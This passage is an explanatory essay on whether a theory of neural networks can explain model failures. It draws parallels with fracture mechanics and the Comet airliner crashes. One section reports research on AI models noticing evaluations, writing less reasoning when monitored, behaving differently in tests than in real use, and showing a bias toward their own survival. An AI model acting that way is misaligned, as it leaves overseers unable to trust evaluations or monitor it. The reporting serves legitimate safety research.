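The loss of a large model sometimes jumps during training. It may recover, or the spike may ruin a run that has already taken weeks of expensive computing. The threshold may explain some of these spikes.

Adam divides each weight's step by $\sqrt{v}$, where $v$ is a running average of the squared gradient. When gradients become small, $v$ shrinks and the steps grow relative to the gradient until they cross the stability threshold. The gradients then grow, but $v$ responds slowly because it keeps 99.9 percent of its old value at each step. Bai, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Preconditioners Trigger Loss Spikes in Adam*, describe how this delay turns a brief instability into a spike. They tested this in the simplest case, a valley with a curvature of 1. Whatever the learning rate, the loss began to spike when $\eta/\sqrt{v}$ reached about 38,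 as the formula predicts.

The explanation also fit the behavior of a small transformer, the type of network behind language models. All seven loss spikes coincided with periods when the curvature along the gradient stayed above the threshold for three steps in a row. This indicator uses the step after the one being assessed, so it is better for diagnosing spikes than for warning of them. Bai and colleagues found more persuasive evidence by changing the suspected cause. When they made $v$ respond faster, spikes became less severe in the small model and less frequent in one with 187 million weights.

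Bai and colleagues have not tested their explanation on much larger models, where several causes may act together. *K2-Horizon* (2026) covers training runs of models with up to 375 billion weights and found that the overall size of the gradient gave little warning of a spike. This result does not contradict Bai and colleagues, because the gradient's size is a cruder signal than the curvature. But it suggests that developers of large models still lack a simple way to predict spikes.

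The diagnosis closest to a good fracture report concerns a slower failure, in which a run looks healthy for a long time and then deteriorates for good. In *The Role of Quantization in Loss Spikes*, Chen, Somasundaram and colleagues (2026) traced this failure to the output layer, which gives every possible token a score. Under AdamW, the scores tend to drift up or down together. This should be harmless, because adding the same amount to every score leaves the probabilities unchanged. But the computer stores the scores in a 16-bit format. Between 256 and 512, this format can represent only even numbers, so scores of 300 and 301 both become 300, although the token with 301 should be 2.7 times as likely as the other.

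Chen and colleagues found that the rounding error grew rapidly before each failure. Coarser rounding made the failure come sooner, and computing the output layer in 32 bits prevented it for as long as they trained. Replacing AdamW with a simpler update rule in that layer alone removed the drift and prevented the failure even in 16 bits. The diagnosis therefore has a trace, a mechanism and successful interventions on two separate steps in that mechanism. However, the models had at most 1.4 billion weights, and the researchers used high learning rates to provoke the problem.

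Developers often repair such failures without a theory. *Foundation Models for Discovery and Exploration in Chemical Space* (2025) describes spikes that permanently damaged the training of a chemistry model. After trying many designs and settings, its developers found that they could prevent the spikes by rearranging the normalization layers and making $v$ respond faster. The second change follows from Bai and colleagues' explanation, and the developers might have needed fewer trials if they had used it.

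### A physics of training and a biology of networks

All these failures concern whether a network learns, and how well on average. Simon and colleagues do not expect learning mechanics to explain everything a network learns. They compare learning mechanics to physics, mechanistic interpretability to biology, and the study of a model's personality and goals to psychology. One reason for the division is that meaning is hard to put into equations. Nobody can write a formula that distinguishes cats from dogs by the brightness of each pixel, which is why people train networks to do it.

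Researchers hope that the theory of training and interpretability research will help each other. A theory of training might show when the assumptions behind sparse autoencoders hold and formally define a feature, which could make the features researchers find less arbitrary. Interpretability research has given theorists a precise result to explain, the discovery that networks use sines and cosines for modular addition.

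Singular learning theory is a rival approach to the same goal, based on work by the Japanese mathematician Sumio Watanabe. It starts from Bayesian statistics, which weighs up all possible settings of the weights instead of following one training run. For a large number of examples $n$, the preferred region of weights is the one with the lowest value of

$$nL + c\,\ln n$$

where $L$ is the region's average loss and $c$ is its learning coefficient. The coefficient is low when many nearby settings of the weights do almost equally well, so it measures the complexity of a solution. Suppose a simple solution has a loss of 0.50 and a coefficient of 10, and a complicated one has 0.49 and 100. The simple one wins until there are about 104,000 examples, and then the preference switches. Researchers in this school suspect that real training also moves through a series of such switches.

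Researchers have measured the coefficient in several kinds of network. In deep linear networks, where mathematicians can calculate the true value, the estimates agreed well with it. Jesse Hoogland and colleagues tracked it through the training of a small two-layer language model. The periods in which it rose or fell matched changes in what the model could do, such as learning common pairs of words and, later, continuing a sequence that had appeared earlier in the text. The coefficient can show when a network is reorganising, but researchers need other tools to find out what has changed. The formula also describes growth in the number of examples rather than training steps, and the link between the two is still a conjecture.

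### What the theory leaves out

One of the two main objections that critics made to learning mechanics in 2026 was that it covers only coarse averages. Even if it succeeded completely, it would not reveal the procedure that a given network uses, so an auditor could not use it to check a model for hidden goals. Simon and colleagues accept this limit, which follows from their comparison with physics. They answer that researchers need to study networks at every level, and that work on the higher levels will go better once the basic quantities are clear.

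The other objection is that the theory has rarely been applied to the most capable language models. The networks it studies are primitive by comparison, and most of its successes explain things that experimenters had already seen. µP is the main exception, and critics point out that much of it follows from a simple calculation. Simon and colleagues reply that a partial theory can be useful before a complete one exists, as µP and scaling laws already are. Scaling laws support this only weakly, because researchers found them by fitting curves and the theory has yet to explain them. Simon and colleagues also concede that theory plays little part in the daily work of training networks.

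The critics are right about the present state of the field, but their objection matters less for diagnosing failed training runs. Chen and colleagues found a specific cause that other developers can look for, and they needed only a simple property of the output layer and knowledge of how computers round numbers. Developers can also use the stability threshold to check whether a learning rate is too high, or µP to work out why a rate that suited a narrow network fails in a wide one.

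No comparable calculation exists for a particular lie or factual error. A model can train without a spike, reach the loss its developers predicted and still threaten an engineer. In the deep linear network, the theory could predict the mistake about the salmon because the training data was a table of four items whose patterns had known strengths. Nobody has a list of the patterns, or their strengths, for the trillions of words that a language model learns from. Some critics therefore think that the main thing missing is a theory of data. Simon and colleagues list such a theory among their open problems and agree that the field needs it, alongside a theory of how networks learn from data.

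## Reasons to think the gap is fundamental

Simon and colleagues expect major progress on a theory of data in the coming years, but sceptics think the obstacles are more fundamental. Some of their arguments, if correct, would mean that a theory of trained networks is impossible. Others would mean only that it is very hard to find, or suggest that it will look more like biology or medicine than mechanics.

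### Each network may be its own material

An engineer who breaks a small titanium test piece, called a coupon, learns something about every fan blade made of that alloy, because titanium atoms are the same everywhere and the manufacturer controls the rest of the recipe. But two networks trained by the same recipe from different random starting weights end up with completely different weights. They may even solve the same task by different methods, as the networks that learned clock addition did. If each network is like a new material, constants measured on one would not apply to the next.

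Some of the difference between two networks' weights is only a difference in the order of their units. Swapping two units in a layer, along with their connections, changes the list of weights but not what the network computes. A layer of 512 units has 512! possible orders, a number with 1,167 digits. Researchers therefore ignore the weights and compare how two networks represent the same inputs. "The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" (Huh et al., 2024) proposes that as networks become more capable, they come to represent the world in the same way, even if one learned from pictures and another from text.

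Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, tested this on 1,024 pictures with matching texts, using 204 pairings of a vision network with a language model. One of their measures looks at neighbours. For each picture, they find the ten other pictures with the most similar activations in the vision network. They do the same for the matching text in the language model, and count how many neighbours the two lists share:

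$$s = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{|A_i\cap B_i|}{k}$$

Here $A_i$ and $B_i$ are the two lists for item $i$, $k$ is their length and $n$ is the number of items. If the lists typically share three of their ten neighbours, the score is 0.3. Unrelated networks would score $k/(n-1)$, or about 0.01.

Other measures compare the whole arrangement of the activations at once, and luck affects these much more. The chance score rises with the width of the networks, and more capable networks tend to be wider. Researchers also usually report the best match among all pairs of layers, so a deeper network gets more chances at a lucky match. To correct for both effects, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the texts so that they no longer belonged to the pictures, and recalculated the score many times. They took the score that only 5 percent of shuffles exceeded, $\tau$, as the new zero:

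$$s_{\text{cal}} = \max\left(\frac{s-\tau}{1-\tau},\,0\right)$$

A raw score of 0.40 falls to 0.14 if $\tau$ is 0.30, but only to 0.39 if $\tau$ is 0.02. The table shows each measure's correlation with the capability of the language model, where 1 would be perfect.

| Measure | What it compares | Before correction | After correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | Whole arrangement | 0.86 | 0.45 |
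| Procrustes distance | Whole arrangement | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| Shared neighbours | Which items are close | about 0.85 | about 0.85 |

More capable networks increasingly agree about which things are alike, but not about how far apart they are. Later work suggests that even the agreement about neighbours is fairly coarse. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) found that agreement shrank as it required the two networks' similarity values to match more closely. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) cites a finding by Koepke and colleagues that the overlap between neighbour lists of any fixed length, such as ten items, drops sharply on larger test sets. That makes sense, because ten neighbours are the closest 1 percent of a thousand items but only 0.01 percent of a hundred thousand. When the lists grow in proportion to the test set, the overlap holds steady.

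This makes it easier to list the kinds of feature to expect in the next model, but harder to find constants, which depend on distances. However, metals are less uniform than the argument assumes, since laboratories have to measure the constants in the Paris law again for each new alloy. Unlike samples of an alloy, copies of a model are identical, so a measurement made on one copy applies to all the others, which may be serving millions of people. At least one quantity from the theory of training, the stability threshold, also carries over between networks. The argument shows that a theory of networks may need expensive new measurements for every model, but not that those measurements are impossible.

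### A very large file may have no short explanation

Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott argue in AI Frontiers that researchers want an account of an enormous model that is both detailed and short enough for a person to grasp, and that these goals are incompatible. The weights of an advanced model fill terabytes, while a paragraph takes up less than a kilobyte, a billionth of a terabyte. If a paragraph could capture what the weights do, they reason, engineers could probably have built a far smaller model. They quote Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, who said in 2018 that if there were simple rules for spotting a pedestrian in an image, someone would have solved the problem long ago.

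A kilobyte is 8,000 binary digits, so there are $2^{8000}$ possible explanations of that length. There are $2^{8{,}000{,}000{,}000{,}000}$ possible terabyte files, so almost none of them has a short description. Trained weights are not a random file, and the clock-adding network has a short explanation because its task has one. But nobody knows of a short explanation for recognising pedestrians or giving medical advice.

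However, an investigator doesn't need to explain the whole model. The complete design of an MD-11 would not fit in a paragraph either, but a description of the groove in its bearing does. The explanation of why Claude 3.5 Haiku invented a paper by Andrej Karpathy was also short, because most of the model's weights had nothing to do with the mistake.

This reply works only for failures with few causes. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 10,000 features each raise the score of a wrong word relative to the right one by 0.0003. Together they raise it by 3, which multiplies the ratio of the two words' probabilities by $e^3$, or about 20. Removing any one feature changes that ratio by 0.03 percent. An investigator could list all 10,000 features, but most people would not accept the list as an explanation. Nobody knows how common such failures are. They may account for many of the prompts that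 Anthropic's tracing method could not explain, or the method may have missed a simple cause.

Hendrycks and Hiscott want researchers to start from higher-level patterns, as meteorologists forecast the weather without following each molecule, and they favour methods that read and change patterns of activity across many neurons. So their argument, if it succeeds, calls for a different kind of theory and doesn't show that understanding is hopeless. They object that a short explanation loses the edge cases, where the dangerous failures happen. But a higher-level theory leaves out detail too, just as a weather forecast that is right about a region can miss a storm over one runway, so their objection is also a problem for their own proposal.

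### What no procedure can decide

Two mathematical results often come up in arguments that nobody can ever check an AI system completely. The older is Rice's theorem, which Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953. It concerns properties of a program's behavior rather than its code. If some programs have such a property and others lack it, no single procedure can correctly decide, for every program, whether it has the property.

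The proof is by contradiction. Suppose a checker could determine whether any program will ever print the word "launch". For any program $P$, you could write a new one that runs $P$ with its output hidden and prints "launch" if $P$ finishes. Running the checker on the new program would therefore show whether $P$ ever finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can determine this for every program, so the checker cannot exist.

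The theorem still allows proofs about particular programs, which programmers produce all the time. It does not apply to a single pass through a neural network, because a pass always ends after a fixed number of operations. With 100,000 possible tokens and a limit of 1,000 tokens, there are $10^{5000}$ full-length prompts, and someone could in principle try them all. The theorem does apply to an AI agent that runs in a loop with unlimited memory, though no real computer has unlimited memory.

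Running $10^{5000}$ trials is impossible, so the practical question is whether a shortcut exists. Verifying a network means deciding whether any input within given limits produces a forbidden output. In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues proved that this problem is NP-complete for networks built from piecewise-linear units that turn negative sums into zero. A proposed answer to an NP-complete problem is easy to check, but no known method finds answers quickly in every case, and a fast method for one such problem would yield fast methods for all of them.

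The proof shows that a network can encode a logic puzzle. Take a condition such as "$x_1$ is true, or $x_2$ is false, or $x_3$ is true", with 1 for true and 0 for false. One unit can test it:

$$c = 1 - \max\bigl(0,\; 1 - x_1 - (1-x_2) - x_3\bigr)$$

The result is 1 if at least one of the three parts holds and 0 if none does. A network can test hundreds of such conditions in parallel and add up the results, with a few more units to keep the inputs close to 0 or 1. Its output can then reach the number of conditions exactly when the puzzle has a solution, and deciding whether a puzzle of this form has a solution is a standard NP-complete problem.

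Katz's group also checked real networks designed for an aircraft collision-avoidance system. Each had 300 of these units, and every unit is either on or off, so there were up to $2^{300}$, or about $10^{90}$, combinations to consider. The group's program could rule out huge numbers of combinations together, which allowed it to prove several safety properties, although some proofs took hours. NP-completeness describes the hardest cases, and the networks people build need not be among them. But language models are vastly larger, and nobody can write "harmful answer" as a limit on a few output numbers.

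Predicting fracture would also look hopeless if engineers had to calculate it atom by atom, since a cubic millimetre of titanium contains about $6\times10^{19}$ atoms. Fractography works because a few quantities, such as the stress intensity at the crack tip, are enough for most purposes. Learning mechanics is a search for such quantities in neural networks, and it deliberately aims for accurate predictions of typical behaviour rather than guarantees about the worst case.

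One remaining difference is that people search for prompts that will break a model's safety training, whereas a bolt has no opponent looking for the load that will break it. For security, the worst case can matter more than the average. The formal limits therefore rule out a universal checker and make a complete guarantee for a large model seem unlikely. They do not prevent an investigator from diagnosing a failure that has already happened, because the investigator already has the input.

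Another line of research is closer to diagnosis. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) cite proofs by Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham that many questions about a network's circuits are computationally hard, and they suggest that interpretability may have fundamental limits. They avoid the computational difficulty in their own experiments by using networks small enough to search almost completely, but they find a separate problem there.

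### Too many explanations for one small network

Méloux and colleagues trained a network with two hidden layers of three units each to compute XOR, which outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. They then searched in two ways for every explanation that passed the field's usual tests.

One was to start from circuits. They tested every possible subset of the network's units and connections, and kept the 85 that still computed XOR perfectly on their own. For each of these circuits, they listed every way of reading its units as logic gates, such as AND and OR, that fitted the activations. They found 45,543 readings in all, an average of 535.8 per circuit.

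The other was to start from an algorithm. XOR can be computed as "A or B, but not both", or as "A without B, or B without A". The researchers took these two candidate algorithms and searched for units that behaved like the intermediate steps of each. In a perfect match, changing a step in the algorithm always had the same effect on the output as changing the corresponding units in the network. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm.

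One unit can support rival readings. For example, a unit that adds its two inputs has an activation of 0 when both inputs are 0, 1 when one of them is 1, and 2 when both are. It is an OR gate if any activation above 0.5 is treated as "true", and an AND gate if the threshold is 1.5. Neither reading is false, but it would be more natural to say that the unit counts. Some of the 45,543 readings may exist only because the researchers required every unit to be a logic gate.

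The problem got worse with size. As the hidden layers grew from two units to five, the median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000. No network had exactly one. However, training a network on several functions at once reduced the number, up to about four functions, presumably because the network had less spare capacity. A language model is much larger than these networks and computes many more functions, so the results do not show which effect would be stronger. In a network trained to tell handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

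Engineering explanations are not always unique either. Méloux and colleagues mention that classical mechanics has two formulations, Lagrangian and Hamiltonian, which describe the world in different terms and make identical predictions. The rival explanations of USAir flight 427 are a more troublesome example. But Boeing and the NTSB disagreed about a physical event, and a better flight recorder could have settled the dispute. The researchers studying the XOR network already had every number in it, and the explanations still fit equally well.

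The circuits are less puzzling if you think of them as redundant. Suppose an engineer removed one of two lugs from a joint, found that the joint held, and concluded that the remaining lug had been carrying the whole load, when it had carried only part. Similarly, a circuit that can do the job alone isn't necessarily the one that does it in the complete network. Stricter tests would help, and Méloux and colleagues suggest requiring an explanation to account for the components it leaves out as well as those it includes.

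They also consider a more relaxed view, on which an explanation only has to let people predict and control the network's behaviour. That seems right for most diagnoses. If two explanations of a harmful answer imply different repairs, or predict different behaviour on some new prompt, the developer can test them. If no test could distinguish them, it makes no practical difference which one the developer believes. The experiments show that passing the current tests is weak evidence for an explanation, which is a serious problem for the field now, but they don't show that better tests are impossible.

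### A wrong answer is not a physical event

A crack is a physical feature of a part, but whether a model's answer is wrong can depend on facts outside the model. Suppose a model correctly names a country's prime minister on Monday, the prime minister resigns that night, and the model gives the same name on Tuesday. If the developer has changed nothing and replays the same request, every weight and activation is the same on both days, but the answer is now wrong. So no law about weights and activations alone could separate right answers from wrong ones.

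The philosopher Saul Kripke made a general version of this point in 1982. He imagined an operation called "quus", which gives the same result as addition when both numbers are below 57 and otherwise gives 5. A machine that answers 5 when given 68 and 57 is broken if its designer meant it to add, but works correctly if its designer meant it to compute quus. Examining the machine's wiring can't settle which is true, because that depends on what the designer intended.

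Kripke was writing about machines of every kind, though, which weakens the case for treating networks as special. Engineers design shear pins to snap under too much load and protect the rest of a machine. A snapped shear pin looks much like any other overstressed pin, but it has done its job. Whether a broken part has failed depends on what people wanted from it. Materials science has no equation for that and doesn't need one, because it only has to explain the break, and somebody else sets the standard. Similarly, physiology can explain why a patient's blood pressure is high, while doctors decide what level to treat by looking at what happens to people with high blood pressure.

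Aircraft engineering and AI differ mainly in how easily people can translate a standard into something measurable. An engineer can turn "the engine must stay on the wing" into a load in newtons and then test the joint without consulting anyone. No one can turn "do not give harmful advice" into a condition on activations, which is the missing specification that Byrnes worries about. The nearest thing is a probe, which developers can trust only as far as someone has tested it.

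Some kinds of error should be easier to find inside a network than others. When a model lies, it gives one answer although its activations represent another, so an investigator could hope to find both sides of the mismatch in the network. When a model is merely out of date, one side of the mismatch is in the outside world. This argument shows only that a theory of networks cannot define failure by itself. Such a theory could still explain an answer that people have already judged to be wrong.

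### Models that notice they are being tested

Metal behaves the same way on a test rig as in an aircraft if the loads and surroundings match, but recent language models may behave differently when they are being tested. The AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body that tests models before release, warns in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several of the properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening. In one AISI test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96 percent of runs whether it might be under evaluation, according to the Chinese news report *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (凤凰网, 2026). Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that evaluators were reading it. OpenAI found that its agents wrote noticeably less reasoning when told that a monitor was watching.

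Awareness of being tested has already influenced the results of alignment evaluations, as Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026), in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, point out. A small calculation shows why this matters. Suppose a model misbehaves 10 percent of the time when it takes a situation to be real and 1 percent of the time when it suspects a test. If it suspects a test in 70 percent of test runs, the measured rate is

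$$0.7\times1\% + 0.3\times10\% = 3.7\%$$

If it has the same suspicion in only 10 percent of real use, the true rate there is 9.1 percent, about two and a half times as high.

Those misbehaviour rates are invented, and the best measurements so far show the opposite pattern. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared how six models behaved in a test of whether they respect warnings and in similar situations in real use. All six did worse in the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points according to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026). The models mentioned being tested in 57.0 to 83.7 percent of test runs and 4.6 to 23.5 percent of real cases, so they clearly could tell the difference much of the time.

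The models' performance depended on what they thought the test was for. Models that correctly guessed it was about respecting warnings succeeded in 61.3 percent of attempts. Those that thought it was about resisting planted malicious instructions succeeded in only 22.8 percent, presumably because they took the warning for one of those instructions. Performance did not change significantly when Hsu and Arnesen told a model only that it was being evaluated, but it moved a long way in opposite directions when they told it the right or the wrong purpose. The match between tests and real cases was only approximate, and six models is a small sample, but the result suggests that the distortion has causes that researchers can study and partly correct for. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* reports that models that did better in the test also tended to do better in real use, so the test was still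 useful for comparing them.

Researchers can also alter a model's recognition of tests directly. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) changed the activations of a small Llama model along one direction and made it worse at telling tests from real use. Random changes of the same size did not. *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) applied a similar method to a larger model, Llama 3.3 Nemotron 49B, while measuring how often it showed a bias towards its own survival. Suppressing the recognition of tests left the rate almost unchanged, so the original measurement was probably sound. Strengthening the recognition cut the rate from 56.7 to 39.9 percent, so a model that often suspected a test would have looked safer than it was.

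Medicine has long dealt with subjects who react to being examined. Blood pressure often rises at the clinic, so doctors send patients home with a monitor, and researchers testing a drug don't tell patients whether they are taking it. The problem is also smaller for diagnosis than for prediction. If investigators replay a real failure exactly, the model gets the same input and computes the same activations, so it can't react to the investigation. It can detect a difference only if they change the record or have to invent a reply from a website or program it was using.

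Prediction is likely to get harder, because each generation of models is better at spotting an artificial setting. OpenAI says that an environment that seemed realistic to one generation may be obviously artificial to the next. To suppress a model's recognition of tests, researchers must first find the activations responsible and make sure they have found them all. Trust in a test of a network that recognises tests therefore depends partly on understanding the network, whereas a metals laboratory can trust its test rig without a complete theory of metal.

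## Reasons to think the gap is temporary

Metals laboratories broke test pieces for about a century before anyone could calculate how fast a crack would grow. People who expect a theory of neural networks often rely on histories like this one, in which the technology and its failures came before the theory.

### From a broken axle to cracks in glass

On 8 May 1842, a train was carrying people back to Paris from a festival at Versailles when an axle on its leading locomotive snapped. The carriages behind piled up and caught fire, and more than 50 people died. Axles like this one broke under loads they had carried many times before. Iron is crystalline from the start, but many engineers saw that the broken ends looked crystalline and wrongly believed that vibration had slowly turned tough, fibrous iron into brittle crystals.

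August Wöhler, a Prussian railway engineer, replaced the guesswork with measurements. From the 1850s until 1870 he repeatedly loaded axles and test bars and counted the cycles until they broke. The count depended mainly on the range of stress in each cycle, and iron and steel seemed to withstand a small enough range forever. Engineers could read a safe stress off a curve. But the curves gave the life of an intact specimen, so an engineer who found a crack in an axle could not use them to work out how much longer the axle would last.

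In 1921 Alan Griffith, of the Royal Aircraft Establishment at Farnborough in England, calculated when an existing crack will spread through glass. A spreading crack releases energy stored in the stretched glass, but creating new surface uses energy up. The crack runs once the release covers the cost, at a stress of

$$\sigma = \sqrt{\frac{2E\gamma}{\pi a}}$$

where $E$ is the stiffness of the glass, $\gamma$ is the energy needed to create a unit of new surface and $a$ is half the length of the crack. A crack four times as long halves the stress that the glass can bear. The formula badly underestimates most metals, because the metal ahead of a crack stretches and absorbs far more energy than the new surface does. It also covers only a single load. Engineers in the 1940s therefore still had no way to calculate the growth of a fatigue crack in an aircraft.

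### What the Comet's designers calculated

The British manufacturer de Havilland began designing the Comet in 1946, and the aircraft carried its first paying passengers on 2 May 1952. It flew about twice as high as other airliners, so its cabin had to hold a pressure of 8.25 pounds per square inch, about 50 percent more than usual.

According to the Ministry of Transport and Civil Aviation's *Report of the Court of Inquiry into the Accidents to Comet G-ALYP* (1955), the designers calculated a stress of about 190 newtons per square millimetre near the corners of the windows, in an alloy that could bear about 450. But their figure was an average over two or three inches of skin, and the stress at the edge of a window would be higher. They did not think anyone could calculate that peak reliably, so they depended on tests.

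British rules required a cabin to withstand one and a third times its working pressure without permanent damage. De Havilland tested to twice the working pressure. The company believed a cabin that survived this test would never fail by fatigue in normal use, and the Air Registration Board, which wrote the rules, agreed. Nobody had a theory to check this rule of thumb against.

In 1953, after regulators began drafting fatigue requirements for cabins, de Havilland applied the working pressure 18,000 times to a front section it had already used for the overload tests. A fatigue crack finally started from a small defect at the corner of a window. Since the company expected a Comet to make about 10,000 flights, the margin looked ample.

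On 10 January 1954, Comet G-ALYP broke up near Elba, killing all 35 people on board. The airline grounded its Comets while a committee listed possible causes and judged fire the most likely. Engineers then modified the aircraft to address all of them, fitting steel plate around the engines in case a turbine blade broke, though none ever had on that type of engine. The committee considered the cabin, but de Havilland's designers thought the 18,000 cycles had removed any doubt about its fatigue life. Lord Brabazon, who chaired the Air Registration Board, wrote that the changes covered "every possibility that imagination has suggested". Passenger flights resumed on 23 March. Sixteen days later another Comet, G-ALYY, broke up near Naples, killing all 21 people on board.

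### A whole aircraft in a water tank

Arnold Hall, the director at Farnborough, took over the investigation, and on 18 April he decided to test a complete cabin. His staff put Comet G-ALYU, which had already made 1,230 pressurised flights, in a specially built tank. They filled the tank and the cabin with water, then pumped more into the cabin to raise the pressure. With air, a burst would have been as violent as a 500-pound bomb and destroyed the evidence. They also bent the wings repeatedly to imitate gusts, and after roughly every 1,000 simulated flights they raised the pressure to a third above normal.

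The cabin split at the corner of a window after 1,830 simulated flights. Algae in the water had stained part of the broken surface, so the crack must have been open for several cycles before it spread rapidly.

| Cabin | Pressure cycles | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| De Havilland's test section | 18,000 | Fatigue crack at a window corner |
| G-ALYU, in the tank | 3,060 | Burst from a window corner |
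| G-ALYP, Elba | 1,290 | Broke up in flight |
| G-ALYY, Naples | 900 | Broke up in flight |

Hall's staff measured the stress at the windows only after this. They fixed strain gauges, which record how much the metal stretches, near the corners. From the readings they estimated a peak stress of about 300 newtons per square millimetre, two-thirds of the alloy's strength. De Havilland objected that its own test at double pressure would then have produced nearly 600, enough to tear the cabin apart.

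The reply also helped to explain the 18,000 cycles. Metal at the corners of the test section had stretched permanently instead of breaking. When the pressure came off, the surrounding skin squeezed the stretched metal, so later cycles put less tension on it. Shot peening protects fan blades in a similar way. The Court accepted the stretching as at least a partial explanation. FAA's *De Havilland DH-106 Comet 1* points out that the Comets that carried passengers had never had this protective overload. From 1956, British rules required manufacturers to fatigue-test a complete cabin that they had not already used for strength tests.

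The tank test had shown that a Comet's cabin could fail early, but not that G-ALYP's had. To reconstruct the break-up, Hall's staff released wooden models of the aircraft from a balloon and photographed how the pieces fell. After reviewing where the wreckage lay, they extended the search back along the flight path, and in August they received a piece of the cabin roof that an Italian fishing boat had pulled up. It contained two small windows for radio aerials. The break had started there, and specialists found signs of fatigue at a bolt hole near the corner of one window. Paint marks and scratches showed that pieces of the cabin had struck the wings while the wings were still whole, so the cabin had burst first.

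Walter Tye, the Air Registration Board's chief technical officer, was not fully convinced. He thought it improbable that two aircraft would fail at around 1,000 flights if 3,060 was a typical life. Hall's staff answered that when nominally identical structures are under high stress, one can last nine or more times as long as another, and that a single test could not show the average life. Tye could not suggest another cause, and the Court found that fatigue of the cabin had destroyed G-ALYP. The Naples wreck was too deep to recover, and the minister told the British Parliament that the Court could give no positive answer about that accident (Hansard, 1955).

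Hall's team diagnosed the Elba crash without a formula for crack growth, which is good evidence that diagnosis can come before theory. But they already knew that metal fatigues, how to recognise a fatigue crack, and which load to repeat in the tank. They had a good list of failure mechanisms and the traces they leave. Investigators of a neural network can repeat a failure far more easily than Hall could, but their list is much less complete.

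### The theory that came afterwards

In 1957 George Irwin, of the US Naval Research Laboratory, made Griffith's idea usable for metals. He proposed that a crack runs when the stress intensity at its tip, $K$, reaches a critical value, the alloy's fracture toughness. $K$ rises in proportion to the stress and to the square root of the crack's length. A laboratory can measure fracture toughness, so engineers did not have to calculate the energy that a crack uses up. Paul Paris and his colleagues then connected $K$ to fatigue. Leading journals rejected their first paper, which appeared in a university periodical in 1961, and the Paris law in its familiar form followed in 1963. With both results, an engineer could calculate the length at which a crack would run and the number of cycles it would take to reach that length.

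In *The Real Story of the Comet Disasters*, Withey (2019) applied these methods to the Comet. After the inquiry, Farnborough had kept testing retired Comets in the tank and recording how their cracks grew. The cracks began to spread uncontrollably at 15 to 18 centimetres, from which Withey calculated a toughness of 49.5 megapascals times the square root of a metre. He derived an exponent of 5 for the Paris law from the growth records. With these values he calculated a life of 1,272 flights for G-ALYP, which had made 1,290.

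The method is less accurate than this match suggests. With an exponent of 5, a 1 percent error in the stress changes the calculated life by about 5 percent, and Withey knew the right answer in advance. Still, a designer who had measured the stress at the corners and used this method could have seen that a small crack there might destroy the aircraft long before 10,000 flights. The exponent also weakens Tye's objection. The cabin in the tank lasted 3.4 times as long as the one that failed near Naples, and since $1.28^5$ is about 3.4, a 28 percent difference in local stress would be enough to explain this.

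The next lesson came from an F-111, an American military aircraft that lost a wing over Nevada on 22 December 1969 after only about 100 hours of flying. Both crew members died. A steel fitting in the wing had been cracked since manufacture, and inspectors had missed it. The Air Force responded with a new approach called damage tolerance, which it made a requirement in 1974. Designers assume that every critical part already contains the longest crack an inspector might miss, calculate how it will grow, and schedule inspections to find it before it becomes dangerous. The FAA adopted similar rules for airliners in 1978.

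The Air Force also chilled its F-111s to make the steel more brittle and put heavy loads on their wings. A fitting with a dangerous crack would break on the ground. If a fitting survived, any crack in it had to be shorter than a known length, so engineers could calculate how long the aircraft could safely fly before the next test.

De Havilland had also relied on an overload test, but without a theory it could not tell what a pass meant. By Withey's figures, raising the cabin pressure by a third reduces the length at which a crack in the skin becomes fatal from about 16 centimetres to 9. A cabin that passes therefore has no crack in that skin longer than 9 centimetres, but it may have a shorter one that is growing quickly. G-ALYP passed a test at this pressure in November 1953 and broke up after another 474 flying hours, or roughly 170 flights.

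The Comet helped create this theory by drawing researchers to the subject and providing unusually detailed records of cracks in a real aircraft. Irwin's work owed more to the welded cargo ships that had cracked in two during the Second World War. The Paris law came 121 years after the Versailles crash, and another 15 years passed before American airliners had to be designed around it.

### Steam, flight and anaesthetics

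Simon and colleagues offer steam engines and aircraft as precedents for learning mechanics. Thomas Newcomen's engine was pumping water out of mines in 1712, but Sadi Carnot did not publish his analysis of heat engines until 1824, and thermodynamics took shape only around 1850. Aerodynamics developed faster. The Wright brothers flew in 1903, and by 1918 Ludwig Prandtl had a theory that engineers could use to calculate the lift of a wing.

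Researchers can also measure a network much more easily than Hall could measure a cabin. His staff needed a huge tank and a complete airliner for one result, and the Court called tests of many cabins "virtually impracticable". A researcher can train a thousand small networks and see how much they vary. This advantage shrinks for the largest models, which are so expensive to train that a developer may have only one.

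Timothy Nguyen of Google DeepMind also thinks the gap could close. In *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence*, he calls the present lack of understanding "historically contingent rather than inevitable", because mathematical theory guided some earlier approaches to machine learning. But he gives reasons the gap might last. Developers can improve a model fairly predictably by adding data and computing power, so they have less need to explain it. Railway companies had no such alternative when their axles kept breaking. Each generation of models also brings new abilities and new ways to fail, so researchers have to explain something that keeps changing, whereas Wöhler was studying much the same kind of axle in 1870 as when he started.

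A more basic problem with the precedents is that people choose them because a theory eventually arrived. Doctors prescribed aspirin for about seventy years before John Vane showed in 1971 how it reduces pain and inflammation, but surgeons have used ether since 1846 and scientists still disagree about how general anaesthetics cause unconsciousness. Nobody has a complete list of technologies and how long each went without a theory, so we cannot estimate the typical delay from the famous cases. A missing theory also matters less when people can notice and correct mistakes in time. Anaesthesia became very safe without a settled theory because anaesthetists watch each patient closely and can adjust the dose within seconds.

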